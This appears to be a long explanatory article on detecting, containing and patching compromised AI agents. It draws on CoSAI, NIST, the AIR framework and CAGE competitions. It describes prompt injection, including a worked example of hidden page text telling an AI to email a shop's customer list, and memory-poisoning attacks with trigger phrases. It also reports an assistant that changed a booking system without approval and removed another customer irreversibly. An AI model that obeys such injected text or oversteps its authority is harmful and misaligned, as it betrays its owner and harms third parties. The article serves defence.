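# Automated patching and rapid response when AI agents are compromised

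## AI agent compromise and the response to it

An AI agent is a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands), email or a database. Unlike a plain chatbot, which takes a prompt and returns a reply, an agent works in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as observing, reasoning and acting: the agent looks at the current state of the task, picks and carries out an action, and reasons over the result before picking the next one. Many agents also keep some memory for the length of a task and some in a database that they search in later sessions. An agent that does useful work usually holds credentials, which are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let it act under an account.

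An AI agent is compromised when the agent, its credentials, its memory or its tools serve purposes its owner did not authorise. Rapid response means noticing this in the agent's logs and limiting the harm while it is still small. Automated patching means letting software choose, write or install the repair. Both have become practical concerns as organisations give agents more access. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from five countries, including the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), sorted the risks of such systems into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability.

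### Routes to compromise

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its owner or user. Suppose a company runs an agent that sorts customer email and can look up invoices. A stranger sends a message that ends by asking any AI assistant reading it to forward last month's invoices to an outside address. If the agent complies, it uses a valid account and a valid tool call for the wrong purpose, without anyone having broken in. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an open project under the standards body OASIS, lists this as indirect prompt injection and uses "prompt injection" for text that a user types directly into the system.

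An attacker who steals an agent's access token can act as the agent from another machine without having to trick the model. One of CoSAI's case studies shows how this works, though it involves no AI agent. In March 2019, a former Amazon Web Services employee exploited a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One to obtain temporary credentials from the cloud's metadata service, which supplies them to machines running there. The attacker used the credentials to reach more than 700 storage buckets and copy the personal data of over 106 million people. The firewall's account had permissions it did not need. Logs recorded the intrusion but triggered no alarm, and the bank learned of the theft from an outsider.

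Poisoned memory works more slowly. In an attack called MINJA, which CoSAI summarises from a research paper, the attacker needs only ordinary user access to the agent. The attacker sends harmless-looking queries that lead the agent to write faulty reasoning into its own memory. When another user later asks about a particular patient or product, the agent retrieves the planted record and follows it as a worked example. A second research attack, AgentPoison, plants records that the agent retrieves when a request contains a short trigger phrase. On three test agents, the trigger retrieved the planted records at least 82% of the time and led to the attacker's intended outcome at least 63% of the time. Accuracy on ordinary requests fell by 1% or less, so an owner who monitors only the quality of everyday answers would probably not notice the attack.

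Attackers can also compromise an agent through its tools. The agent's owner may install a connector built to steal data, or a legitimate one with a flaw that outsiders exploit. The software around the model can also have flaws, whether in the framework that turns the model's output into tool calls, the web interface, or the underlying libraries. Security teams are most familiar with this last group because these are ordinary software vulnerabilities.

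These routes often combine. A web page with injected instructions can lead an agent to reveal its token and save a false instruction in memory. If the team only blocks the page, the token is still exposed and the false instruction is still in memory.

An agent can also exceed its authority with no outside attacker. In a notice of 11 August, ASD (2026) described an AI assistant that a user had asked to make a booking at an Australian gym. The assistant made the booking, but it also altered the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes beyond the permitted period. It removed another customer from a waiting list as well, and could not reverse this. Responders do much the same as after an attack. They halt the agent, withdraw its access, undo what they can, and prevent a repeat. The standard definition of an incident also covers this case. *Incident Response Recommendations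 and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition from US law, which includes violations of security policies and acceptable-use policies, whoever commits them. The repair is easier to trust than after an attack because there is no adversary who will try again by another route.

### What the logs must record

Telemetry is the logs and measurements a system records about its own activity, such as tool calls, logins and network connections. Conventional telemetry misses much of what matters here. As the consultancy RockCyber points out in its *AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026), a prompt injection sits inside a model's input and never appears in a firewall log. CoSAI gives a list of attributes for AI systems to record, and for an agent the indispensable ones come down to seven:

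- The identity that acted, whether a person's account or a machine's. It shows a responder which credentials to revoke, and whether someone used the agent's token outside the agent.
- The tool the agent called. The sequence of tools shows which systems the agent touched and so how far the harm could have reached.
- The arguments of the call, such as a recipient, a file path or a database query. Sending email is routine for a mail agent and sending the invoice archive to an unknown domain is not, but without the arguments the two look alike.
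- The source of the content the agent read before it acted: which message, page, document or memory record. With this a responder can trace an injection to its origin and look for other agents that read the same thing.
- The result, meaning both what the tool returned and what the model wrote. It establishes whether an attempted action succeeded and what there is to undo. CoSAI advises keeping the raw output, because a model will not in general produce the same output twice from the same input, so responders cannot count on reconstructing the event by running it again.
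- The time, which puts records from several systems into one order. It also gives a basis for estimating the time to contain, the interval between the start of a compromise and the moment its spread stops.
- The version of the model and of its configuration, including the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions). It shows whether the behaviour began with an update, and which earlier state would be safe for a rollback, the return of a system to an earlier known state.

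The log fields are most useful when joined. In the invoice example, the log might show that the agent read a stranger's message at 9:02, searched for invoices at 9:03 and sent an email with attachments at 9:04. Each of these actions is normal on its own. A responder can detect the attack by linking the source of the 9:02 message to the recipient of the 9:04 email, but only if the three records share a session identifier, which is why CoSAI asks for one.

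Because prompts contain personal data and storage is finite, CoSAI recommends putting privacy controls on prompt logs and deciding during system design how long to keep them. The logs also need to be stored where the agent cannot write, since a compromised agent could otherwise alter them. Capital One found that logs alone are not enough. In July, ASD (2026) urged organisations to combine logs of agents' actions and outcomes with alerts on unauthorised behaviour and a way to interrupt or halt an agent.

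### The stages of a response

The guide by Nelson and colleagues is the third revision of Special Publication 800-61 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Most organisations' incident plans use terms from this series or something like it. The 2012 revision presented incident response as a cycle of four phases that a separate team worked through occasionally. Incidents were relatively rare at the time, and the team usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so the 2025 revision treats response as part of everyday risk management. The Govern, Identify and Protect functions cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. A strand called Improvement runs alongside all six.

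Incident response consists of detection, containment, eradication, recovery and learning. Detection means finding suspicious events and deciding whether they amount to an incident. Containment stops harm from spreading before anyone has repaired its cause, for example by disabling an account or isolating a machine. Eradication removes the attacker's way in and anything left behind that would let them return. Recovery restores normal service, from clean backups if need be, and confirms that it works. Teams used to leave learning until the end, but Nelson and colleagues want them to share each lesson as soon as they have it.

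The guide places both containment and eradication in the Respond function. A containment measure may be an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours, a temporary one that lasts two weeks, or a permanent solution. Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting security software carry out some containment and eradication automatically, but recommend that incident handlers always be able to choose the action manually.

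*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) gives three reasons why this carries over only partly to agents. First, whether an agent's action is harmful often depends on intent and context, so a fixed rule about permitted actions may not settle it. Second, agents keep producing new plans, which fail in new ways. Third, side effects build up across many steps and tools, which makes the damage harder to bound and undo than damage to a single machine.

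CoSAI keeps the NIST stages and gives AI-specific steps for them. Its containment advice depends on the system's design. For a model with memory, responders reset the memory and isolate the session; for one that retrieves documents, they quarantine the data source; for an agent, they disable tools and tighten authorisation. Eradication depends on where the damage is. Responders remove poisoned data and rebuild the search index built on it, restore a damaged model to a secure version, and give a weak deployment new prompts and stronger controls. CoSAI recommends attempting the original attack again before the system returns to production.

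The framework also includes sample playbooks, written in a format that people or software can execute. The one for prompt injection begins with a scan of user input, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration. If a user typed the injected text, the playbook suspends the session and calls for a human to review the prompt history. If the text came from the web, the playbook applies stricter filtering to the retrieved documents, and if it was in the agent's configuration, the playbook takes the agent offline. Every branch then alerts the security team and records the event.

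AI systems differ most from the machines that older response plans covered in how evidence has to be handled. Responders who purge a poisoned memory before copying it destroy the best record of the attack, so CoSAI tells them to take forensic copies before containment. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a paper about compromises that lie dormant until triggered, recommends recording hashes (short fingerprints that change whenever a file changes) of the model, startup prompts, tool descriptions, plugins, memory databases, search indexes and policy settings, because comparing model weights alone can miss the most likely hiding places. For the same reason, replacing the model does not end the incident, and the team needs to rebuild each changeable part from a protected copy that it knows to be good.

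### What counts as a patch

Strictly, a patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. Patches can fix a flawed library or a badly written connector, but they can't fix many of the failures that affect agents. For example, a mail agent may forward invoices to a stranger even though its code contains no bug.

Responders therefore use the word "patch" for several kinds of repair. A virtual patch is a filter or rule that blocks exploitation of a vulnerability without changing the software itself. A permission change takes away access the agent did not need. Removing poisoned data cleans a memory or document store. A behaviour fix is meant to stop an agent from repeating a harmful action. It can be retraining, a guardrail rule (a check that blocks planned actions matching a described pattern) or an update to a classifier (a model that sorts inputs or actions into harmful and harmless).

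The AIR system built by Xiao and colleagues can turn an incident into a behaviour fix. After each tool call, AIR selects the rules that apply to that tool and has the agent check whether each rule's condition has been met. In their example, if the agent has copied a sensitive file into an unprotected directory, it deletes the copy, confirms that no other sensitive file is exposed, and ends the task. It then writes a guardrail rule that blocks any future plan to copy files from system directories into user-level folders. This rule would block a repeat of the incident, but it would also block harmless copies between the same places.

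Many of the signals and first steps in the following table come from CoSAI's playbooks and log attributes. The pairing is approximate, because a real incident may need fixes from several rows.

| Kind of compromise | Typical signal | First containment step | Lasting fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A tool call unrelated to the user's task, soon after the agent reads outside content | Suspend the session and quarantine the content | Permission change, so that an agent reading outside content cannot send data out freely; behaviour fix |
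| Stolen credentials | The agent's identity in use from an unfamiliar machine, or with no matching agent session | Revoke the credentials | Permission change: new credentials with narrower access, plus repair of the leak |
| Poisoned memory | The same odd reasoning in separate sessions, traceable to one memory record | Copy the suspect memory, then cut the agent off from it | Removal of poisoned data, with checks on what enters memory |
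| Malicious or vulnerable tool | Connections or data access that the tool's purpose does not explain | Disable the tool | Removal of a malicious tool; software patch for a vulnerable one |
| Flaw in the software around the model | Malformed requests, crashes, or commands missing from the agent's plan | Virtual patch, or isolation of the affected service | Software patch |
| Agent exceeds its authority | A valid action outside the limits of the task, with no suspicious content before it | Halt the agent and reverse what is reversible | Permission change; behaviour fix |

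Some of these steps are much faster than others. Revoking a token can take a single command, but someone has to write and test a software patch. Careful teams then use a staged rollout, releasing the patch to a small share of systems first and to more only if those keep working normally.

### Adaptive cyber defence

Adaptive cyber defence changes its own rules, permissions or configuration in response to what it observes. A general design for such systems comes from systems administration. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) proposed computing systems that manage themselves within goals that administrators set. In this design, each component has a manager program that monitors it, analyses what it finds, plans a change and executes it. All four steps use a shared store of knowledge.

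For the mail agent, monitoring means collecting the log fields above. Analysis links the stranger's message to the outgoing invoices and classifies the activity as an attack. The plan might be to revoke the agent's right to send attachments, quarantine the message and add a guardrail rule. Execution makes those changes through the mail system's controls. The knowledge store holds the agent's normal pattern of work, the owner's policies and the available fixes. The loop then starts again, and monitoring shows whether the changes worked.

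In 2003, Kephart and Chess described a self-healing system that would diagnose a fault from its logs, match the diagnosis to a known patch, install the patch and retest. If no patch existed, it would alert a human programmer. In their example, an accounting system installs five new software modules. Minutes later, tests find faulty output from three of them, the system reverts to its old version, and a diagnostic program identifies the module responsible. It sends a ticket to a developer, who debugs the module. The software detects, contains and diagnoses the fault, but a person still writes the fix. Nie and colleagues have since described agents that locate a fault, write a patch and validate it in one loop.

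Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would first collect information, then advise, and finally act on lower-level decisions as trust in them grew. Security teams now disagree about how much of the response to automate when an agent is compromised. Some would automate all of it, from the alert to the installed fix. Others would let software contain the compromise immediately but leave the repair until there is time to understand the cause. A third group would keep people in charge of consequential changes, even if waiting for their approval slows the response.

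These positions differ on four questions. How much time do defenders have before a compromise does serious harm? Are alerts reliable enough to trigger action, when any false positive (an alert raised on harmless activity) could interrupt legitimate work? Do quick fixes stop the attack permanently without breaking something else? And can attackers exploit the automation, for instance by causing it to shut down a healthy system?

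## The case for automating the response from alert to fix

Supporters of full automation argue that attacks move faster than people can respond. An attack can go from gaining access to stealing data without a pause because software carries out most of it, while the defence waits for a person to open the alert, read the logs and get permission to act. A compromised AI agent widens the gap because it already has credentials and tools that an intruder would otherwise have to find. Hiring more analysts shortens the queue of alerts, but a person still has to work through each one.

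Google Cloud executives Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) argue for automation using products their company sells in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*. They write about ordinary company networks, but most of their reasoning also applies to AI agents. They cite an estimate that attackers now exploit a vulnerability, on average, seven days before its patch comes out, and a study in which organisations took a median of 43 days to finish patching. They call the period of exposure the remediation gap. Slow staff are only part of the cause. The trade publication SC Media points out that a company may depend on software it does not control, or on applications too fragile to patch quickly.

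Google sells several AI agents to cover this gap. One investigates alerts, gathers evidence and gives a verdict with an explanation. According to Ramsey and Chakravarty, it has handled more than 5 million alerts and cuts a typical investigation from 30 minutes to 60 seconds. At 30 minutes each, those alerts would have taken people about 2.5 million hours, so many of them would probably not have been investigated otherwise. A second agent reads threat reports and a customer's own telemetry, writes new detection rules and tests them on synthetic log entries. A third searches old logs for attacks that nobody noticed. Google also lets customers connect its agents to fixed playbooks for containing an attack.

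These are a vendor's figures, and Ramsey and Chakravarty do not report how often the verdicts were right. In June 2026 only the investigating agent was generally available, and the other components were still in preview. Their only worked example is an audit of Google's defences against a recent attack on Axios, a widely used JavaScript library. The rule-writing agent simulated the attack and found that existing rules caught the middle of it but missed the first step, a malicious installation script, and the last, a connection to the attacker's server. Google then wrote rules for both. The audit shows how one incident can improve a defence, though it used only simulated logs of an attack that people had already analysed.

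A team could contain an attack in seconds and repair the cause the next week, so speed alone does not justify automating everything. Supporters of automation reply that waiting for the repair also does harm. While an agent's email tool is switched off, customers go unanswered, and the owner comes under pressure to switch it back on. A company may also run hundreds of copies of the same agent, and a page that misled one can mislead the others. If an automated system turns the first incident into a rule within minutes, the remaining copies are protected before they reach the page, whereas a human team might take weeks to record the same lesson in a report.

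Companies already automate part of the response to an alert. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) notes that production systems run playbooks that isolate or rebuild a machine without human involvement when an alert matches a known signature. Full automation would extend this to incidents that match no signature, and to the repair itself. Google does not automate the response fully and leaves critical, high-impact actions to analysts (Ramsey and Chakravarty).

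### The pipeline

Automating the response from alert to fix means linking nine steps so that each one starts the next without anyone's approval.

| Step | Takes in | Produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect telemetry | Tool calls, content the agent read, logins, connections | Time-stamped records that the agent cannot alter | A crucial field is missing, or records arrive late |
| Correlate signals | Records from several systems | One timeline for each session | Without a shared identifier, one attack looks like several routine events |
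| Classify the incident | The timeline, the assigned task, the agent's normal behaviour | A type of incident, with a severity and a confidence level | A false positive, a missed attack, or the wrong type |
| Contain | The classification and a list of what the agent can reach | A withdrawn tool, revoked token or suspended session | It comes too late, leaves a route open, or stops legitimate work |
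| Find the cause | Saved copies of the session, the content and the configuration | An account of what allowed the attack | The analysis stops at the first plausible cause |
| Generate a fix | The cause, the relevant code and the existing rules | A guardrail rule, permission change or software patch | The fix covers only this exact attack, or blocks too much |
| Test the fix | The fix, the recorded attack and a sample of ordinary work | A pass or fail, with a list of harmless tasks affected | The tests leave out whatever the fix breaks |
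| Release it | The tested fix | A new version on a few agents, then on all | An error reaches every agent at once, or some copies never update |
| Watch for recurrence | New telemetry and a description of the incident | Evidence that the fix works, or a new alert | The attacker changes method and the absence of alerts looks like success |

Containment comes before anyone knows the cause, so the software has to choose how to contain the incident based on how it classified the alert. A classification error affects every later step. If the software mistakes a routine mailing for theft, it will withdraw a tool, look for a cause that does not exist and write a rule that blocks legitimate work.

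Small error rates also add up over nine steps. If each step went right 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would go right only 63% of the time (0.95 to the ninth power). A good pipeline should do better because testing catches some bad fixes and monitoring catches some fixes that do not work. But neither helps much with kinds of error that nobody thought to look for.

The pipeline also needs the power to withdraw tools, change permissions and install code, which is more than most of the agents it protects can do. Nie and colleagues reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on security agents and concluded that researchers had built agents that could act, but not yet agents with limited authority or auditable behaviour.

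### A worked example

In this example, with invented details and times, a shop that sells heating parts runs a support agent that can open web pages, look up customer records and send email. At 14:02:10 a customer asks whether a valve fits a boiler described on a hobbyist's website and includes the link. The agent opens the page at 14:02:25. The page contains instructions below the boiler's specifications, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. At 14:02:41 the agent retrieves 1,900 customer records, and at 14:02:58 it calls its email tool with the records attached.

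The shop's mail system holds attachments to unfamiliar addresses for 60 seconds before sending them, so the pipeline has until 14:03:58 to stop this one. By 14:03:00 it has combined the log entries into one timeline, which shows that a question about one valve led to a search covering 1,900 customers. The recipient's address appears in the web page but not in the shop's records. At 14:03:09 a classifier labels the session a probable prompt injection of high severity.

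At 14:03:11 the pipeline saves copies of the session, the page and the agent's memory. It then deletes the waiting email, suspends the session and withdraws the email tool from every copy of the agent. The time to contain is 46 seconds from the opening of the page. An analyst who started at once and took 30 minutes would have finished after 14:30, long after the email had gone. But the 60-second hold matters as much as the fast pipeline. Without it, the records would have left at 14:02:58, and containment 13 seconds later could only have prevented another theft.

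The search for a cause takes until 14:08 and finds two faults. The program that prepares web pages for the agent should remove text that a human visitor cannot see, but a bug lets white-on-white text through. The agent's database account also allows it to retrieve any number of customer records at once.

A language model drafts a guardrail rule that blocks every email with an attachment to a new address. The pipeline tests it by replaying the recorded attack and 400 ordinary sessions from the past week. The rule stops the attack but also 31 legitimate messages, most of them to first-time customers. A second draft blocks any plan to send more than one customer's records outside the company. It stops the attack without stopping any of the 400 ordinary sessions. The pipeline releases this rule to one agent in twenty at 14:16 and to the rest at 14:30, then restores the agents' access to the email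 tool.

The software patch takes longer. A coding agent changes the page-preparation program to discard text whose colour matches the background. The new version passes its tests at 14:50, and a staged rollout reaches every agent by the next morning. The pipeline also limits the database account to the customer named in the current request.

Three days later, another website carries the same instruction in ordinary visible text. The patched program lets it through, as it should, because a visitor could read it. The agent can no longer retrieve the full list, and even if it could, the guardrail rule would block the email. But an attacker who asked for a single customer's record would get past the rule, which covers only messages with more than one record.

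### AIR

AIR, which turns an incident into a guardrail rule, covers most of this pipeline inside a single agent. Xiao and colleagues describe it as the first incident-response framework for language-model agents.

A developer first writes response rules, each with three parts. The trigger is the tool whose use activates the rule, the check describes in plain English what counts as an incident, and the remedy specifies how the agent should respond. In one example, the trigger is a mouse click, the check is whether the email just opened came from an untrusted sender, and the remedy is to close the message and delete it. Writing rules in plain English allows them to include ideas such as "untrusted" that are hard to capture with a fixed pattern.

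AIR runs extra code at two points, called hooks, in the agent's loop. The response rules run after each tool call. The agent evaluates each check using the current state of its environment, the latest result and some recent context, and carries out any remedy with its own tools. The guardrail rules run after the agent makes a plan and before it acts.

To write a guardrail rule, AIR collects the agent's plan, the tool call, the state of the environment and the check that was met. The agent condenses these into a short description of the risky behaviour. This description becomes the condition of a new rule, which takes effect without anyone approving it.

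Xiao and colleagues tested AIR on three agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5. A code agent wrote and ran programs for RedCode, a set of risky coding tasks. An agent in a simulated home handled household objects for SafeAgentBench, where hazards include fire and electric shock. A computer-use agent operated a web browser for RiOSWorld, which includes phishing and account fraud. Xiao and colleagues counted only the tasks that produced an incident, because in many tasks the agent refused or failed to carry out the risky action. The table totals their results across risk categories.

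| Agent and benchmark | Risky tasks | Incidents | Detected | Remedied | Repeat prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code agent, RedCode | 750 | 567 | 542 | 122 of 122 that could be undone | 535 |
| Household agent, SafeAgentBench | 250 | 143 | 143 | 134 | 138 |
| Computer-use agent, RiOSWorld | 210 | 47 | 44 | 43 | 43 |

AIR detected between 94% and 100% of incidents, but in 18 of the 25 RedCode categories the damage was irreversible by then. It detected all 25 cases in which the code agent posted sensitive files online, but only after the files were public. The shop's support agent would have the same problem. AIR would check the email call only after the agent had made it, so it would still need something like the 60-second hold.

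AIR's detection was weakest for a programming bug called a missing default case, where it caught 19 of 30 incidents. Xiao and colleagues explain that the agent often had not written the bug. But they also say they excluded tasks without an incident, so either the count or the explanation must be wrong.

To measure learning, Xiao and colleagues ran the same sample of tasks three times and kept the guardrail rules from one round to the next. Over 100 tasks, the code agent's incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0, and the household agent's fell from 67 to 5 to 2. The computer-use agent's incidents fell from 8 to 1 to 0 over 50 tasks. The code agent needed only nine rules, so each rule must have covered several related tasks. This is the best evidence that a system can learn from incidents, but it applies only to repeated tasks because the later rounds contained no new ones.

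The remedies that developers wrote in advance also made a large difference. When Xiao and colleagues removed them and left the agents to work out their own responses, the rate of successful remediation fell from 92% to 81% for the household agent and from 98% to 77% for the computer-use agent. Responses took about 30% longer.

AIR raised no false positives on 50 safe household tasks or 35 safe browser tasks. The household tasks were a fair test because each closely resembled a dangerous one, such as putting a potato in the microwave instead of a fork. The browser result is much weaker evidence. The agent completed only 8 of those tasks. It failed the other 27 because it could not cope with the web pages, so it may never have reached the steps where a false alarm was likely. At the 95% confidence level, zero false positives in 50 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%, and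 zero in 8 tasks with a rate of up to about 31%. Xiao and colleagues report no false-positive test for the code agent. They also don't report how often the guardrail rules written by AIR blocked harmless plans.

The timings support the case for automation. After a rule was triggered, AIR took an average of 7 to 12 seconds to recognise an incident and another 11 to 26 seconds to carry out the remedy. Writing a guardrail rule took between 36 and 94 seconds. The whole sequence therefore took about two minutes at most, faster than a human team could manage. However, AIR also slows ordinary work. Safe household tasks went from 27 to 40 seconds and safe browser tasks from 65 to 91, so they took about 1.4 times as long. Xiao and colleagues suggest reducing the delay by filtering out obviously harmless actions or by running the checks on a smaller model in parallel.

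Developers wrote the rules in these tests by hand. When GPT-5 wrote them instead, using a description of the agent, three sample rules and examples of risky tasks, detection fell to 85% for the code agent, 96% for the household agent and 89% for the computer-use agent. Some of the model's rules were too narrow, such as one about metal forks in microwaves that missed other dangerous objects. Others were so vague that they risked false alarms, and some gave impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues concluded that people should check and correct rules written by a model. But in AIR's own design, a model writes every guardrail rule and nobody checks it.

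AIR's detection rates would probably be lower in practice. The developers wrote their rules from the benchmarks' lists of risks, so the tests measured how well AIR handles dangers already described. People judged whether each response had succeeded, which a deployed system would have to do automatically.

In AIR, the agent that caused an incident also decides whether one has happened and repairs it. This may work for an honest mistake, such as pouring coffee on a television. But after a prompt injection, the text that misled the agent is probably still in its recent context when it checks for an incident. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on the quality of the agent's reasoning and suggest referring low-confidence cases to a person, but a misled agent could still be confident. They did not test AIR against an attacker who studies a guardrail rule and looks for a way around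 it.

### Autonomous defenders in simulated networks

Researchers have also tried to automate the defence of whole networks, mostly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a higher score. The most widely used test is CAGE, a series of competitions run by the Technical Cooperation Program, an international defence-research partnership. Entrants submit a defender to face scripted attackers in a simulated network. CAGE tests whether software can choose containment and recovery actions by itself. It does not cover writing patches, and because the simulated victims are ordinary computers, it does not cover dealing with AI agents that act against their owners.

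In the first competition, one attacker headed directly for an important server, and the defender lost 10 points for every step the server was compromised. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that the winning entry lost an average of only 8.09 points over 100 steps, so the attacker almost never took the server. But the networks were small, and the second competition used 13 machines, according to *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026).

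In CAGE 4, a harder challenge, five defenders each protect part of a network and see little of the rest. They can inspect a machine, remove malicious processes, restore it to a clean state, plant decoys or block traffic. According to *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), each run lasts 500 steps and uses a new layout, with one to six servers and three to ten user machines in each subnet. Researchers usually compare new entries with two defenders called KEEP and H-MARL Expert, whose published average scores are −193.68 and −129.53. Scores closer to zero are better. Rice and colleagues reran both and got −191.34 and −131.34.

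Language models did much worse at first. In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave control of the CAGE 4 network to GPT-4o-mini, a small model even then. It averaged a score of −2,547 against a range of attackers, compared with −493 for defenders trained by reinforcement learning. Its runs also took 104 times as long.

A larger model has since done better in another simulator, Cyberwheel. Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah (2026), in *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models*, used Llama-3.3-70B without any training for the task. The model held the attacker's successful moves between machines to about 1% of steps on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 machines, while the reinforcement-learning defenders needed retraining for each size. The attacker was again a script, and the defender could only plant a decoy, isolate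 a machine or do nothing.

CAGE scores overstate what these defenders could do in a real company, partly because CAGE 4 deducts points mainly for lost work and unavailable services. Castro and colleagues object that real attackers often compromise a system without disrupting it. A defender would lose no points if an intruder quietly copied every customer record.

Rice and colleagues found other problems with the scoring. The simulator deducts a point for every order to restore a machine, a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables omit. This penalty accounts for 41% of KEEP's losses and about four-fifths of the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Chance also matters when comparing scores, because KEEP's average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6.3 points, while only 4.65 points separated the top two entries on the leaderboard.

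The scripted attacker also makes the task easier. When Rice and colleagues changed the script so that the attacker did damage sooner and returned more often to machines it already controlled, both reference defenders lost about six times as many points. In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker on records of earlier runs, which made the scores of four CAGE 4 defenders several times worse.

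Defenders can also learn features of a simulator that real networks lack. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that such defenders may score very well in training and then behave unpredictably in the real world. Changing the network layout alone can lower performance. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026) summarises the result of Wolk and colleagues' *Beyond CAGE* (2022) as a significant drop in performance on unfamiliar networks. CAGE 4's changing layouts address part of this problem, but Rice and colleagues know of no company that uses a defender trained by reinforcement learning in production.

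In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions. They trained defenders in a simulator and then tested them on 37 virtual machines running real operating systems and security software. Simulated employees exchanged email and opened files while an automated attacker tried to break in for two hours. The defender could shut down a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. The defender's score combined the harm from the attack with the disruption from its own actions, so lower was better.

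Against an attacker that searched widely, the best trained defender had an average cost of 8,597, compared with 10,875 for doing nothing. Against an attacker that went directly to the payroll server, the same defender had an average cost of 5,812, compared with 2,883 for doing nothing. The defender kept disrupting machines in response to false alerts set off by ordinary employee activity. By these averages, harm from the attack would have to count about 3.4 times as heavily, relative to disruption, for the defender to be worth using. A company that fears the theft of customer records more than a day without a file server might accept that weighting.

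Nyberg and colleagues also gave the job to five people experienced in reading logs. Their average cost was 2,875 against the wide-ranging attacker, about a third of the best trained defender's. Against the direct attacker it was 2,956, roughly the same as doing nothing. They did better mainly because they ignored more of the false alerts, though five people are too few for a precise comparison.

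## The case for containing first and repairing later

A permanent fix needs a diagnosis, a change and a test, and rushing any of them can make things worse. Stopping the harm is much simpler. If a mail agent is sending invoices to a stranger, a responder can remove its email tool without knowing why the agent started sending them. Supporters of containing first would let software do this within seconds and leave the repair to a slower process in which people can check the cause.

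Supporters of containing first trust software more with containment than with repair because less can go wrong. The owner chooses and rehearses the containment steps before any incident, and can reverse most of them by restoring a setting. A fix is new each time and may break something that nobody thought to test. Stopping early also means fewer steps can fail. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the first four steps of the nine-step pipeline would all succeed 81% of the time, compared with 63% for all nine.

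Dick O'Brien, an intelligence analyst at the security company Symantec, argued for containing attacks first and repairing flaws later at a conference in Dublin in November 2026. He said organisations "can't patch their way out of AI" because attackers now exploit many flaws before anyone can install the patch (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). He advised teams to measure their mean time to mitigate, the average time they take to block an attack or limit its effects, instead of their mean time to patch. He cited an attack by AI agents on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which took more than a day to contain.

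### Unpatched and mitigated

Security teams usually record a vulnerability as open until someone installs the patch. Itai Goldman, chief technology officer of the security vendor Miggo, argues in a commentary for SC Media that this hides an important difference. He would separate vulnerabilities that are "unpatched and exposed", which an attacker can still use, from those that are "unpatched and mitigated", which a temporary control stops attackers from reaching.

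Suppose two companies each need four days to test and install a patch. One blocks access to the vulnerable page within four hours, and the other leaves it open. Both report the same time to patch, although the second company was exposed 24 times as long.

Goldman therefore wants teams to keep two clocks, one for reducing the risk and one for the permanent repair. The first starts when a team has credible information, such as a vendor's advisory or odd behaviour in a running system. He argues that waiting for a public exploit would be too late, because his own team used AI to turn a patch for the web-publishing system Drupal into a working attack in 51 minutes. The first clock stops when the team has installed the patch or confirmed that a temporary control works. To confirm it, the team tries the known exploit and some variants, and checks that the vulnerable path is closed and legitimate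 use still works. Without those checks, a team could call a system mitigated just because someone had switched on a filter.

The incident-response standard CACAO, which CoSAI uses for its sample playbooks, already makes a similar distinction between containment and repair. It has one type of playbook for mitigation, which reduces a threat's impact without fully resolving it, and another for remediation, which returns systems to normal.

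The distinction applies especially well to AI agents. No known patch makes a language model immune to prompt injection, so any agent that reads outside content remains unpatched. Its owner can still mitigate the risk by limiting what the agent can do after an injection succeeds.

### Containment steps for an agent

Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) lists four standard steps: revoke the agent's tokens, freeze the software that assigns work to agents, cut outbound connections, and make the agent's document store read-only. Kovrr, which sells AI-governance software, says any competent team can do these in minutes. The table adds milder and more drastic steps, roughly in order of disruption.

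| Step | What it stops | What it breaks | What to save first | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the session | Further actions in that session | One user's task | The session's context and any waiting tool calls | Resume, or restart from the last harmless step |
| Withdraw one tool | One kind of action, such as sending email | Every task that needs the tool | The tool's call log and queue | Switch the tool back on |
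| Narrow permissions | Access beyond the current task | Legitimate work that needs wider access | The old settings and the record of what the agent opened | Restore only the access that the work needs |
| Revoke tokens | Use of the agent's account, including by a thief on another machine | Every connection that relies on those tokens | Token identifiers, their permissions and login records | Issue new tokens, since the old ones cannot return |
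| Cut outbound connections | Data leaving, and contact with the attacker's server | Web browsing, email and outside services | Open connections and recent traffic records | Reopen approved addresses first |
| Make memory read-only | New false instructions entering memory | Notes that the agent keeps for later sessions | A copy of the memory and its history of changes | Remove suspect records, then allow writing again |
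| Isolate the host | Spread from that machine to others | Everything else that runs on the machine | The machine's working memory, disk and list of running programs | Rebuild from a clean copy and reconnect |
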